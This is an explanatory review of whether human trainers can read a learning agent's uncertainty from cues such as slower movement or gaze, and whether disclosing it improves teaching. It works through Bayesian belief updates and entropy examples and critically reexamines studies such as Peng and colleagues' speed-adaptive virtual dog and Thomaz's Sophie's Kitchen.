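# Whether human trainers can read a learning agent's uncertainty from its behaviour, and whether telling them what it believes improves their teaching

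## What is a learning agent uncertain about, and why would its trainer want to know?

In interactive machine learning, a computer program or robot (the agent) learns a task from a person (the trainer) while the two interact. The trainer may reward or punish what the agent does, correct a movement partway through, demonstrate the task, or pick the better of two attempts. These methods exist largely because people find it hard to write a task down as a formula. For example, someone who wants a kitchen tidied in a particular way can usually demonstrate this more easily than program it.

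Teaching a machine is also difficult. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) notes that novices in particular struggle to teach robots by demonstration, contrary to what researchers had expected. Part of the difficulty is that the trainer cannot directly observe what the agent has learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. The trainer works from a mental model, which the review defines as the person's estimate of what the robot has learned and their expectations of how it will behave once deployed.

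Many of these agents compute how sure they are. If the agent displayed this, or the trainer could read it from the agent's behaviour, the trainer might form a better mental model of the agent and teach it better. Researchers have tested this idea mostly in small experiments with virtual characters and robots.

### How a signal changes the agent's belief

In the simplest designs, the agent starts with a list of candidate tasks and gives each one a probability. These probabilities are the agent's belief. A task is usually a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, from which the agent can work out the best action in every state (any situation it may be in). When a signal arrives, the agent updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It computes how likely that signal would be if each candidate were the true task, multiplies each old probability by that likelihood, and rescales the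 results so that they add up to one.

The likelihoods have to come from a model of the trainer. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) proposes one with three parameters. The trainer misjudges whether the agent's action fits the intended task with probability ε. The trainer rewards an action that looks right with probability 1 − µ⁺ and punishes one that looks wrong with probability 1 − µ⁻. In either case, the trainer otherwise stays silent. For a trainer who nearly always responds, Loftin and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and both µ values to 0.1. A correct action then earns a reward with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and an incorrect one with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

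Suppose the agent is a virtual dog in a house of coloured rooms, a setting like the one in *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016). The dog has three candidate tasks: going to the yellow room (probability 0.5), the blue room (0.3) or the red room (0.2). It stands at a crossing where the yellow and blue rooms are north and the red room is east, and it steps north. A reward from the trainer changes the probabilities to 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, while a punishment changes them to 0.11, 0.07 and 0.83.

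Silence is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how the trainer teaches. Silence from a trainer who responds equally often to right and wrong actions changes nothing. If the trainer rewards good steps and ignores bad ones (µ⁺ = 0.1, µ⁻ = 0.9), silence raises the probability of the red room from 0.2 to 0.61. If the trainer only punishes, silence lowers it to 0.04. Loftin and colleagues classified 227 participants by how they taught: 125 mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored errors, 93 responded to both, 6 mostly punished, and 3 rarely responded at all. For more than half of the participants, then, silence suggested that the action was wrong.

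An agent that misjudges when its trainer gives feedback can learn more slowly or fail to learn the task. Loftin and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world with 192 candidate tasks (48 possible goals, each with four possible rules about which obstacles to avoid) and a trainer who mostly rewarded. An agent that correctly assumed this kind of trainer identified the task after 65 steps on average, while one that expected responses to right and wrong actions alike took 153. An agent that expected a punishing trainer failed in most runs, because it counted silence after its mistakes as approval. An agent that inferred the trainer's habits as it learned took 69 steps, almost as few as the agent that started with the right assumption.

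Demonstrations update the belief by the same rule, with a different likelihood. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses the common assumption that the trainer picks action *a* in state *s* with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)). *Q* is the total future reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β expresses how close to optimal the trainer is. When β is zero the demonstrations are random, and when it is high they are almost perfect. Suppose that β is 2, that the only moves are north and east, and that *Q* is one point higher for north than for east if the goal is the yellow or blue room, and one point lower if it is the red room. A demonstrated step north then has likelihood 0.88 if the goal is yellow or blue and 0.12 if it is red, and the belief in yellow, blue and red moves to 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. This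 demonstration, in which the trainer moved and the dog watched, has nearly the same effect as the reward did.

Corrections and comparisons also fit. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every signal as a choice from a set of options, where the person picks something close to the best option for the task they have in mind. What a signal rules out then depends on what else the person could have done. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes and prefers the one that avoids the rug, this rules out every task in which crossing the rug is good. The comparison gives no information about the goal, because both routes end there, whereas a full demonstration does, because the person could have gone somewhere else. Correcting one point of the robot's path gives similar information about the rug to a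 demonstration, but none about the goal, because every corrected path still reaches it.

People would like to use a wider range of signals than most agents accept. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots learning, one cleaning a floor and one pushing a medicine box, and asked how they would help. The 204 answers fell into five groups: evaluating, correcting, demonstrating, supplying information such as a map, and deliberately holding back. One participant would not have moved anything once the robot had begun to learn the best path. An agent that expected a reward for every good step would treat that restraint as evidence against the path. The participants could only watch, so what they said they would do may differ from what they would do with a robot in front of them.

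### Uncertainty about the task and uncertainty about the action

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a belief is. For probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. It is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when all *n* options are equally likely. For the dog's three tasks it comes to 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 1.03 nats, not far below the maximum of 1.10. This is the task entropy.

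The dog can also be uncertain about which way to move. To get the probability that an action is the right one, Peng and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the tasks for which it is the best action. At the crossing, north gets 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and east gets 0.2, so the action entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, about 0.50 nats. If the dog is instead in a corridor from which all three rooms lie north, north gets probability 1 and the action entropy is zero. The task entropy is still 1.03 nats, because the dog's belief about the task has not changed.

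The dog in the corridor therefore acts with complete confidence even though it has little idea which room the trainer wants. Peng and colleagues use a long hallway to make the same point. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) made the general point earlier, in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a learner can be very uncertain about the reward function without being uncertain about what to do in a given state.

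The two entropies also differ after a reward at the crossing. Once the belief stands at 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, action entropy at that spot has dropped to 0.07 nats, while task entropy is still 0.72. The dog is nearly certain which way to go from there but still unsure whether its task is yellow or blue.

Conversely, action entropy can stay high for an agent with perfect knowledge if several actions are equally good, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the dog knows its room and has two equally short ways round a table, the action entropy is 0.69 nats and the task entropy is zero. The 0.69 figure assumes that the program splits the probability equally between the two routes. Peng and colleagues also allow it to pick one arbitrarily, which makes the action entropy zero.

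The trainer may not be able to see any of this. The dog in Peng and colleagues' experiment always follows the best route for the task it currently thinks most likely, so it takes the same path whether it gives the yellow room a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. An observer can work out which task the dog ranks first, but not how much more likely the dog thinks it is than the others, unless the designers add a cue, such as making the dog slow down when its action entropy is high.

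### What the trainer could do with this knowledge

Huang and colleagues give two uses for a better picture of the agent's belief: choosing the next example, and recognising when to stop.

For the first, suppose the trainer wants the dog in the yellow room, and there is a second crossing where yellow lies north and both blue and red lie east. The dog still holds its original belief when it steps north and the trainer rewards it. The effect of that reward depends entirely on where the dog took the step.

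| Where the dog steps north | Rooms that lie north | Action entropy before the step (nats) | Probability of the yellow room after a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | yellow, blue, red | 0 | 0.50 |
| First crossing | yellow, blue | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Second crossing | yellow | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Rewarding every step down the corridor teaches the dog nothing about which of the three tasks is the right one, because a reward there is equally likely under all of them. A trainer who knows where the tasks differ can save the effort for the second crossing.

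In this example, action entropy identifies the best spot. Lopes and colleagues used a related measure to let an agent choose its own questions. Their agent asks for a demonstration in the state where the possible policies (the rules for acting that follow from each candidate task) are most spread out. But entropy is only a proxy for informativeness, which depends on how far the trainer's answer would shift the agent's belief. Bajgar and colleagues describe a grid world with a "jail" that the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally useless, so action entropy is high, and an earlier method that looked for high entropy along the expected route could keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever.

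Huang and colleagues give two reasons why a trainer should know what an agent is uncertain about, even if the agent can choose its own questions. The first is that people who only respond to an agent's queries lose control of the teaching, which can leave them frustrated and disengaged. The second is that a teacher can typically choose more efficient examples than a learner can, because the teacher already knows the task. This second reason holds only if the teacher has a fair idea of what the learner lacks.

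As for stopping, a second reward at the second crossing would take the yellow room from 0.95 to 0.997, and a third would hardly be worth the trainer's time. Real tasks rarely offer such a clean figure. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule based on regret, the amount by which the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour on the task the person has in mind:

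*P*(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α

The ε in this rule is the largest shortfall the person will accept, and α is the confidence the person requires. Counting demonstrations is a poor substitute for the rule, because redundant or ambiguous ones leave the agent as unsure as before. In a small simulated grid, the agent's upper bound on its own regret came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues would let the agent alone decide when it has seen enough, because people often cannot inspect what a robot has learned and tell whether it matches their intent. Self-assessment is therefore an alternative to telling the trainer what the agent believes, at least for deciding when to stop.

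A trainer can stop teaching before the task entropy reaches zero. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish learning the reward function from learning to perform well under it. Once an agent knows that one action is worse than another in some state, it can often ignore how much worse. Some ambiguity also never goes away. As Lopes and colleagues explain, several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, and then even an agent that knows exactly how to behave cannot tell which of them is correct. A trainer who waited for the agent to be certain of its task could therefore wait indefinitely, even though the remaining uncertainty would not affect its behaviour.

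### Three questions that studies often run together

Disclosure means telling or showing the trainer what the agent believes or how sure it is. An experiment on disclosure can test three things, each of which needs its own measurement: whether the trainer reads the agent correctly, whether disclosure changes how the trainer teaches, and whether the agent learns better.

Huang and colleagues measure how accurately a trainer reads an agent's understanding of a rule. They take the trainer's rating of that understanding, scaled from 0 to 1, and subtract the agent's actual performance on the rule. They call the result the mental model discrepancy. If a trainer rates an agent at 0.8 and it performs at 0.5, the discrepancy is +0.3, which means the trainer overestimated the agent.

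Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, instead compare what the trainer meant to teach in a given round with what the robot learned. Their mismatch score is one minus the share of newly learned concepts that the trainer had intended. In one example, the trainer wants to teach "different shapes and colors" but lays out tokens with three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only about colours. They score this round 0.5, a partial mismatch, but their formula as printed gives 0, because the one concept learned was intended and the formula doesn't count the missed concept. Such details matter when comparing two studies that both report a drop in "mismatch".

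Many experiments use a questionnaire instead. Habibian and colleagues cite statements such as "I could tell what the robot had learned", and participants say whether they agree. Agreement shows that the trainer feels informed, but the trainer may still be wrong about what the robot has learned.

Changes in teaching are easier to record. They include the time spent, the number of signals and the parts of the task those signals address. Habibian and colleagues list regret, task success and the error in the learned parameters as measures of the agent's learning, and they warn that parameters close to the right ones do not guarantee the right behaviour.

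The dog example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the dog's trainer sees a display of the three probabilities, correctly concludes that the dog is unsure, and gives ten extra rewards, all in the corridor. The display has changed the teaching, but the dog's probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Something similar happened with real trainers. In one condition of an online study by Huang and colleagues, the agent could not represent one of the features the sorting rule depended on, so it could never learn the whole task. When it showed its guesses, trainers judged its understanding more accurately and gave more examples, but its final performance was worse than without the display. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, trainers who heard that the dog's speed reflected its confidence gave more explicit feedback (rewards and punishments rather than silence), but the dogs learned with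 about the same accuracy and in about the same time.

Trainers can also change how they teach because they have misread the learner. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) analyses 20 published studies of people teaching robots. Some of the robots were not learning, but in three of the studies their scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness made them look as though they were. The teachers altered their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to suit these robots.

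## Do trainers understand an agent that slows down when it is unsure?

Peng and colleagues made some of their virtual dogs take longer over a step when they were uncertain, as measured by their action entropy. They tested whether people would interpret the slowness correctly, and whether knowing what the dog believed would help them train it better. Trainers gave more feedback when the dog moved slowly, but a slow step also gave them more time to respond. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this extra time from the effect of understanding the dog's uncertainty.

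### How the dog's uncertainty sets its speed

Peng and colleagues call their method LAMBDAS, short for Learning Agents Modeling Belief-Dependent Action Speeds. At each step, the program computes the action entropy *H* and converts it into *T*, the number of seconds between one action and the next. With the settings of the final experiment, the formula is

*T* = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + exp(−10(*H* − 0.5)))

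The 1.5 is the difference between the slowest step, which takes 2.0 seconds, and the fastest, which takes 0.5. At the first crossing in the earlier example, *H* is 0.50 and the step takes 1.25 seconds. In the corridor, where *H* is zero, a step takes 0.51 seconds. The curve is S-shaped, so most of the change in step time happens within a narrow range of *H*. A dog that is 91% sure which of two directions is right takes 0.68 seconds to step, while one that finds them equally likely takes 1.81.

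The range of speeds came from a preliminary study with 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker trained two dogs that moved at different constant speeds, chosen from 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 2.0 seconds per step, so 30 people tried each speed. Slower dogs needed more time but fewer actions, and they received more explicit feedback. Peng and colleagues picked these speeds with human response times in mind, which average between 0.54 and 1.094 seconds in the psychological study they cite. Their fastest step is slightly shorter than the quickest of those averages.

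A further 45 workers helped to choose the curve. Each trained two dogs out of three types, whose speed followed the sigmoidal formula, a straight line (*T* = 0.5 + 1.5*H*) or a threshold (2.0 seconds if *H* is above 0.1, otherwise 0.5). For the example dog, the three rules give these times:

| Where the dog is | Action entropy (nats) | Straight line (seconds) | Sigmoidal (seconds) | Threshold (seconds) |
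|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| First crossing, after one reward there | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| First crossing, before any feedback | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Second crossing, before any feedback | 0.69 | 1.54 | 1.81 | 2.00 |

The threshold dog took the longest to train. It moves at its slowest whenever it has even a slight doubt. When it has two directions to choose from, a 3% chance that the other one is right is enough to slow it to its minimum speed. Peng and colleagues preferred the sigmoidal curve to the straight line because more people trained their dogs successfully with it, although they report no significance test for that comparison.

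Under all three rules, the dog's speed reflects only how sure it is of its next action. A trainer who took speed as a sign that the dog knew its task would be wrong in the corridor. The trainer would also be wrong at the first crossing after one reward, where the dog moves fast but is still unsure whether its task is the yellow room or the blue one.

### The experiment

The final experiment had 60 participants, again from Mechanical Turk. They first took a colour-vision test and a tutorial on rewarding and punishing the dog. The tutorial described a punishment as a signal for the dog to consider a different task. Peng and colleagues then tested whether people understood the interface and excluded the 11.3% who failed.

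Each participant trained a dog in three simulated homes, in random order. The commands were "move to the yellow room", "move the blue chair to the purple room" and "move the red bag to the blue room". The third home also contained a red chair, so the dog had to tell two red objects apart. It moved one square at a time and pushed objects by walking into them. A statistical translation model turned the words of each command into starting probabilities for the possible tasks, which the participant's feedback then updated. The commands were fixed, and participants could only reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

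After the third home, each participant trained a new dog in the same three homes. One of a participant's two dogs moved at a constant speed and the other adapted its speed to its action entropy. There were two versions of each:

- **Constant fast:** every step took 0.5 seconds.
- **Constant slow:** every step took 2.0 seconds.
- **Adaptive without an explanation:** steps took between 0.5 and 2.0 seconds, and the tutorial did not mention why.
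- **Adaptive with an explanation:** the dog moved in the same way, but the tutorial told participants that its behaviour changed with how confident it was in its choice of action.

The four conditions had equal numbers of tasks, which works out to 30 participants and 90 tasks per condition. At the end, participants described their training strategy, said which speed they preferred and explained how they thought the adaptive dog changed its speed.

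### How the adaptive dog compared with the constant ones

Peng and colleagues first compared the adaptive dog without an explanation with the two constant dogs. They measured accuracy (the share of tasks that a participant trained successfully), the training time and number of actions until the dog first found an optimal way to do the task, and the amount of explicit feedback. In the table, "significant" means chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 5% of the time.

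| Measure | Adaptive against constant fast | Adaptive against constant slow |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Training time | no significant difference | significantly shorter |
| Number of actions | significantly fewer | no significant difference |
| Explicit feedback | no significant difference | no direct test reported |

The home affected accuracy more than the dog's speed did. Participants did best in the first home, which had no objects. The third was no harder than the second, despite its extra object. The constant fast dog was quickest to train in the first two homes, but in the third the adaptive dog took less time on average, even though it sometimes moved at a quarter of the speed.

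Peng and colleagues conclude that the adaptive dog "dominates" the constant ones, which would normally mean that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Against the fast dog, this holds only if every difference that is not significant counts as a tie. The claim is weaker still against the slow dog, which probably received more explicit feedback than the adaptive dog, and Peng and colleagues wanted to maximise feedback. The amount of feedback differed significantly across the three dogs but not between the adaptive and fast ones, so the slow dog probably accounts for the difference. Slower dogs had also received more feedback in the preliminary study.

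The results support the narrower claim that the adaptive dog needed about as few actions as the slow dog and about as little time as the fast one. That is useful if each action has a downside, such as wearing out a robot or risking breaking an object. The p-values may be somewhat too low, though. Each participant contributed six tasks, and people differ in how well they train, but the tests that Peng and colleagues describe include only the speed condition and the home as factors, not the participant.

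### Why slow steps might attract more feedback

Peng and colleagues also compared slow and fast steps by the adaptive dogs, with and without the explanation. Participants gave significantly more explicit feedback when the dog moved slowly. This is the main evidence that a change of speed can draw feedback to the places where the dog is most unsure.

The simplest explanation is that people had more time to respond. The slowest step gives a trainer four times as long as the fastest. Average response times were 540 to 1,094 milliseconds, so many people would fail to respond within a 0.5-second step, but most would respond within the 1.25 seconds that the dog takes at the first crossing. The preliminary study also supports this explanation, because a dog that always took 2.0 seconds received more feedback than faster dogs, although its speed carried no information about its confidence.

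Peng and colleagues suggest that slow steps gave people time to think and respond, and that fast ones may have made them nervous. One participant felt less stressed when the dog slowed down because "it gives me time to decide whether to reward or punish". This comment does not mention the dog's confidence.

Responses that come too late may also count towards the wrong step. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020), trainers had 500 milliseconds per step, the same as with the constant fast dog, although they could adjust this by 25%. The learner was a simulated car that had to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Ten people judged whether the car's last action was right, and ten others told it which way to accelerate next. The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as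 the judgements.

Bignold and colleagues think delay is a likely reason. A suggestion that arrives one step late is usually still correct, because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next. But a late judgement applies to a new action, which an untrained car picks more or less at random. The people who gave suggestions made most of their errors around the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, which fits this explanation. However, judging every action may also be harder than following a rule about which way to accelerate, and the study had only ten people in each group.

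If late feedback shifted in the same way in the dog's world, a reward meant for the step at the first crossing could be credited to a step in the corridor beyond it, and the dog would learn nothing from the reward. An adaptive dog gives the trainer extra time at the crossing, where a reward is informative, and moves quickly through the corridor, where it isn't. This could help the dog learn even if every trainer thought the slow steps were a fault in the program.

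Slow and fast steps by the same dog also differ in ways other than duration, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of duration. The dog slows down at crossings, where a trainer can see it take a right or wrong turn, and it is more likely to make a mistake there. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learner that made deliberate mistakes received more feedback. Slow steps are also more common early in training, before the dog has learned much, and several earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

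People can associate hesitation with doubt when asked about it. Observers in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) rated a robot as less confident when it paused. Observers in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) judged a robot more confident when it paused for less time and approached faster, but longer pauses also made it seem more fearful. These observers rated a robot's movement but did not have to teach it. Peng and colleagues' participants had to decide within seconds whether each step was right, and no one asked them about the dog's confidence while they were deciding.

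### How many trainers understood the dog's speed?

In a footnote, Peng and colleagues write that they have "no evidence for or against trainers interpreting the agent's speed as confidence", but that the speed changed the trainers' feedback regardless of how the trainers interpreted it. They also report that more participants correctly explained the changes in speed when the tutorial had told them the reason. They do not give the numbers for either condition or say how they judged correctness.

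Of the 60 participants, 52 preferred one type of dog over the other, and 73% of these chose the constant-speed dog because they found it easier to predict or control. Many of those who chose the adaptive dog said that it was responsive and behaved like a real dog, and that they could tell how well it understood the task. They may have been wrong about the last point, because the dog's speed reflects its certainty about its next action, not its understanding of the task.

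Among the participants who explained the speed correctly, 40% preferred the adaptive dog, compared with 22% of those who misread it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.25). If Peng and colleagues sorted all 60 participants into these two groups, the counts that match both percentages and the p-value are 4 out of 10 and 11 out of 50. In that case, only about one participant in six understood why the dog slowed down.

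Each adaptive condition had 30 participants, and more of them answered correctly with the explanation than without it. If there were ten correct answers in total, at most four of the 30 people without an explanation worked out the reason for themselves, and between six and ten of the 30 who had received the explanation gave it correctly at the end. Some of the others may have understood it but answered vaguely, or forgotten it after training two dogs. Still, Peng and colleagues could not assume that people who were told about the cue understood it.

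The groups of 10 and 50 are also too small and uneven to show whether understanding the dog makes people like it more. The speed of the constant dog a participant had trained seemed to matter at least as much. Of the participants whose constant dog was fast, 36.7% preferred the adaptive one, compared with 13.3% of those whose constant dog was slow (p = 0.07). People who have just struggled to keep up with a fast dog may welcome one that sometimes slows down, whether or not they understand why it does.

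### What the explanation changed

Participants who received the explanation gave significantly more explicit feedback than those who did not. Accuracy, training time and the number of actions were similar in the two conditions. Peng and colleagues suggest that understanding the dog's speed may have made people more involved in the training, but leave testing this to future work.

The explanation could have increased feedback without helping participants tell when the dog was unsure. A tutorial that describes a dog as more or less confident may make people think it needs encouragement, or that the researchers want them to respond more often. If participants were using the dog's speed to judge its uncertainty, the extra feedback should fall mainly on its slow steps. Peng and colleagues plot feedback on fast and slow steps for both conditions, but they report no test of whether the explanation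 increased the difference between fast and slow steps.

More feedback might not produce faster learning if the extra signals fall where all the candidate tasks call for the same action, or if they come too late to affect the results. Peng and colleagues stopped measuring training time when the dog first found an optimal way to do the task, so later feedback could make the dog more certain but could not shorten the recorded time. A dog can reach this point with little certainty. The example dog does so from the start if the trainer wants the yellow room, which it already ranks first.

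How much an extra signal adds also depends on what the dog would have learned from silence. If the trainer usually ignores wrong steps, and the dog knows this, the dog can already take silence as evidence that a step was wrong, so a punishment adds fairly little. If the trainer responds equally often to right and wrong steps, the dog learns nothing from silence, and everything it learns about a wrong step comes from the punishment.

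Mechanical Turk workers mostly seem to respond to both right and wrong actions. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked them to train various characters to chase away objects that appeared every two seconds. In 151 of the 178 sessions with a dog, the trainer gave explicit feedback on more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones. If Peng and colleagues' participants had similar habits, their silence carried little information, and extra feedback at a crossing should have helped the dog. That makes it less likely that the extra feedback was redundant, and more likely that it was given where it didn't help or after the clock had stopped. It is also possible that the feedback did help and the study was too small to detect the improvement.

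The explanation could have had an effect even though the results were "similar". Suppose participants trained 80% of the tasks successfully in both conditions. With 90 tasks in each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would run from about −12 to +12 percentage points, so the data would be compatible with either a substantial benefit or substantial harm. The true interval is probably wider, because the 90 tasks came from only 30 people.

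To show that the explanation makes no practical difference, researchers would have to choose the largest difference they would consider negligible and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If accuracy were 80% and that limit were 5 percentage points, they would need about 490 independent tasks in each condition, more than five times as many as Peng and colleagues had.

The comparison also tests the effect of telling people about the cue, which is weaker than the effect of understanding it. On the estimate above, at most ten more people, a third of the group, understood the dog's speed with the explanation than without it. If understanding raised a trainer's accuracy by 15 points, the group's average would rise by no more than 5, which is probably too small for a study of this size to detect. Peng and colleagues' second question, whether people train better when they correctly understand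 what the agent believes, therefore remains open.

### A dog that slows down at unrelated moments

A useful control would be a dog whose speed varies just as much but is unrelated to its confidence. For example, it could replay the sequence of fast and slow steps from another participant's dog. The two dogs would then have the same average speed and the same number of slow steps, but the control dog might slow down in a corridor and speed up at a crossing.

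If trainers responded as much to the control dog's slow steps as to the adaptive dog's, the increase in feedback would not depend on a real link between speed and confidence. Researchers would have to compare steps at similar places and stages of training, since crossings and early mistakes attract feedback anyway. The control would also show whether the timing of the slow steps helps the dog learn. If both dogs received the same amount of feedback but the adaptive dog learned faster, the likely reason would be that more of its feedback came at informative places.

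However, this control would not reveal what the trainers believed. Someone who takes every slow step as a sign of doubt would respond to the control dog as well, because they cannot see that its speed is meaningless. To separate the effect of believing the dog is unsure from the effect of extra time, researchers could show everyone the same movement but tell some participants that the dog slows down when it is unsure, and others that the delays come from a slow internet connection. Both groups would have the same amount of time to respond, so any difference in where they gave feedback would come from what they believed about the dog.

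Another option is to keep the time for responding constant while varying how quickly the dog visibly moves between squares. The program could accept feedback for two seconds after every step, then start the next one. Researchers could also pause the training occasionally and ask trainers how sure they think the dog is about its next move. Comparing the answers with the dog's action entropy at that moment would directly measure whether trainers read the agent correctly. The questions might also draw trainers' attention to the speed, so some participants would have to train without them.

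### Later work on the same idea

No direct replication of the experiment seems to have appeared. In *Animal training techniques teach robots new tricks*, a Washington State University press release, Fredrickson reported that the researchers had begun to work with physical robots. Fredrickson also wrote that the slower movements "let the user know" that the dog was unsure, but the experiment did not establish this. Peng's doctoral dissertation, *Learning from Human Teachers* (2018), describes the result more carefully: a change of speed can "implicitly" motivate trainers to give more feedback when the learner is less certain how to act. That can be true whether or not the trainers notice the learner's uncertainty.

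Several of the same researchers later tested whether trainers adjust their feedback to what they think of a learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour to be bad, alright or good in the first two rounds, then looked at the feedback for one step in the last round. The same step in the same place could receive positive or negative feedback, depending on how the trainer saw the dog's behaviour. So trainers form an impression of a learner as they watch it, and this affects how they teach. But the impression here came from how well the dog had performed, and the experiment did not vary the dog's speed to show confidence.

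Huang and colleagues later studied speed as a sign of confidence again, this time with 87 people who taught a virtual agent to sort objects into bins. The agent showed which bin it expected the trainer to choose. In one version its speed reflected its confidence in that guess, and in another its speed was fixed.

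## Can people read doubt from gaze, gesture and the timing of movement?

At best, a trainer could judge from the virtual dog's speed how unsure it was, but not which actions it was choosing between. Gaze and gesture can show both, because a robot can look at or point to the things it is unsure about. Several small experiments have tested this with people who were teaching. In other studies, people only watched videos of robots or hands and rated how confident the movement looked.

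### A simulated cook that looks at its options

Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), describes Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which the player teaches a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. In the first version, players could only reward or punish. But 15 of 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, and Thomaz took this as an attempt to tell Sophie what to use next. A later version therefore let players guide Sophie by clicking on an object.

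Sophie learns a value for every action in every situation. In the gaze experiment, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each action whose value was at or near the highest. Sophie looked at only one object before acting if one action was clearly best, but looked for up to five seconds if five were close. If the player clicked on an object during this time, Sophie chose among the actions that involved it. As with action entropy, a long series of looks does not always mean a lack of knowledge. If two ingredients could go into the bowl in either order, even a fully trained Sophie would look at both.

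Over 75 people played the game online. Thomaz compared players who could give rewards, punishments and guidance with others who had the same controls but also saw the gaze. The degrees of freedom of the tests imply that this comparison included 53 players. Those who saw the gaze gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more options, compared with 36% for those who did not. They gave 79% of it when Sophie had three or fewer, compared with 85%. Situations with exactly three options count towards both figures, so the overlap has to come out before the shares add up to 100%:

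| Sophie's close options | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze | Share expected from waiting time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% | 42% |
| Three | 21% | 27% | 28% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The last column is a rough estimate of the effect of extra time alone. Sophie always waited the same time for guidance without the gaze, but with it she waited a second longer for each option. The estimate assumes that players click at a steady rate during the wait, and that the waits average 1.5, 3 and 4.5 seconds in the three rows. If so, the longer waits would have shifted the guidance more than the gaze did. As with the virtual dog, extra time alone could therefore explain the result.

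The evidence for the shift is also modest. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. In a two-tailed test, the rise from 36% to 48% would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.054).

Thomaz did not report what players thought Sophie's gaze meant. One way to find out would be to check whether they clicked on the objects Sophie had just looked at. The game logged both the clicks and the gaze, but the published comparison covers only the timing of the guidance.

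It also does not include how quickly the agents learned. According to the thesis abstract, transparency improves learning, and Thomaz did find that Sophie learned better from players who could give guidance than from players who could not. However, everyone in the gaze experiment could give guidance, so that comparison does not show whether gaze improved learning. Moving guidance to moments of high uncertainty should make less of it redundant, since a click adds little when Sophie is about to do the right thing anyway. But an agent can also strongly favour the wrong action, and then it needs guidance even though its uncertainty is low.

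### Robots that look up, point or shrug

Thomaz also tested several signals on Leonardo, a robot with an expressive face. Participants taught it the names of three buttons and then told it to switch them all on. In one condition, Leonardo looked at whatever the participant pointed to, shrugged when it failed to understand, and nodded to confirm each stage. In the other, it looked straight ahead and nodded or shook its head only in answer to a question. Thomaz analysed 18 of the 21 sessions, nine in each condition.

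Participants who saw the signals checked what Leonardo had learned much less often, asking it to point to a button 1.4 times on average, compared with 6.9 times for the others (p = 0.015). Those who saw the signals could correct a mistake at once if Leonardo looked at the wrong button during the lesson. They finished the whole task in 105 seconds on average, compared with 176 for the others, although this difference was not significant (p = 0.082).

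The signals saved time only in sessions with two or more errors, which averaged 112 seconds with the signals and 293 without (p = 0.008). Sessions with at most one error took slightly longer with the signals, averaging 90 seconds compared with 82. Judging from the group averages, the comparison for sessions with two or more errors involved only six people in one condition and four in the other. Most of the signals showed what Leonardo was attending to or that it had missed a word or gesture, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can read a learner's doubts about its task.

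The same is true of Junior, a robot about ten inches high that learned what it could do with five objects by poking and grasping them. Thomaz and Cakmak, in *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, had 14 people place the objects in front of it. When an object was too near or too far for Junior to centre it in its camera image, it could not act. For half the participants, it then raised its head towards the person and lowered it again. Nobody had told them about this behaviour.

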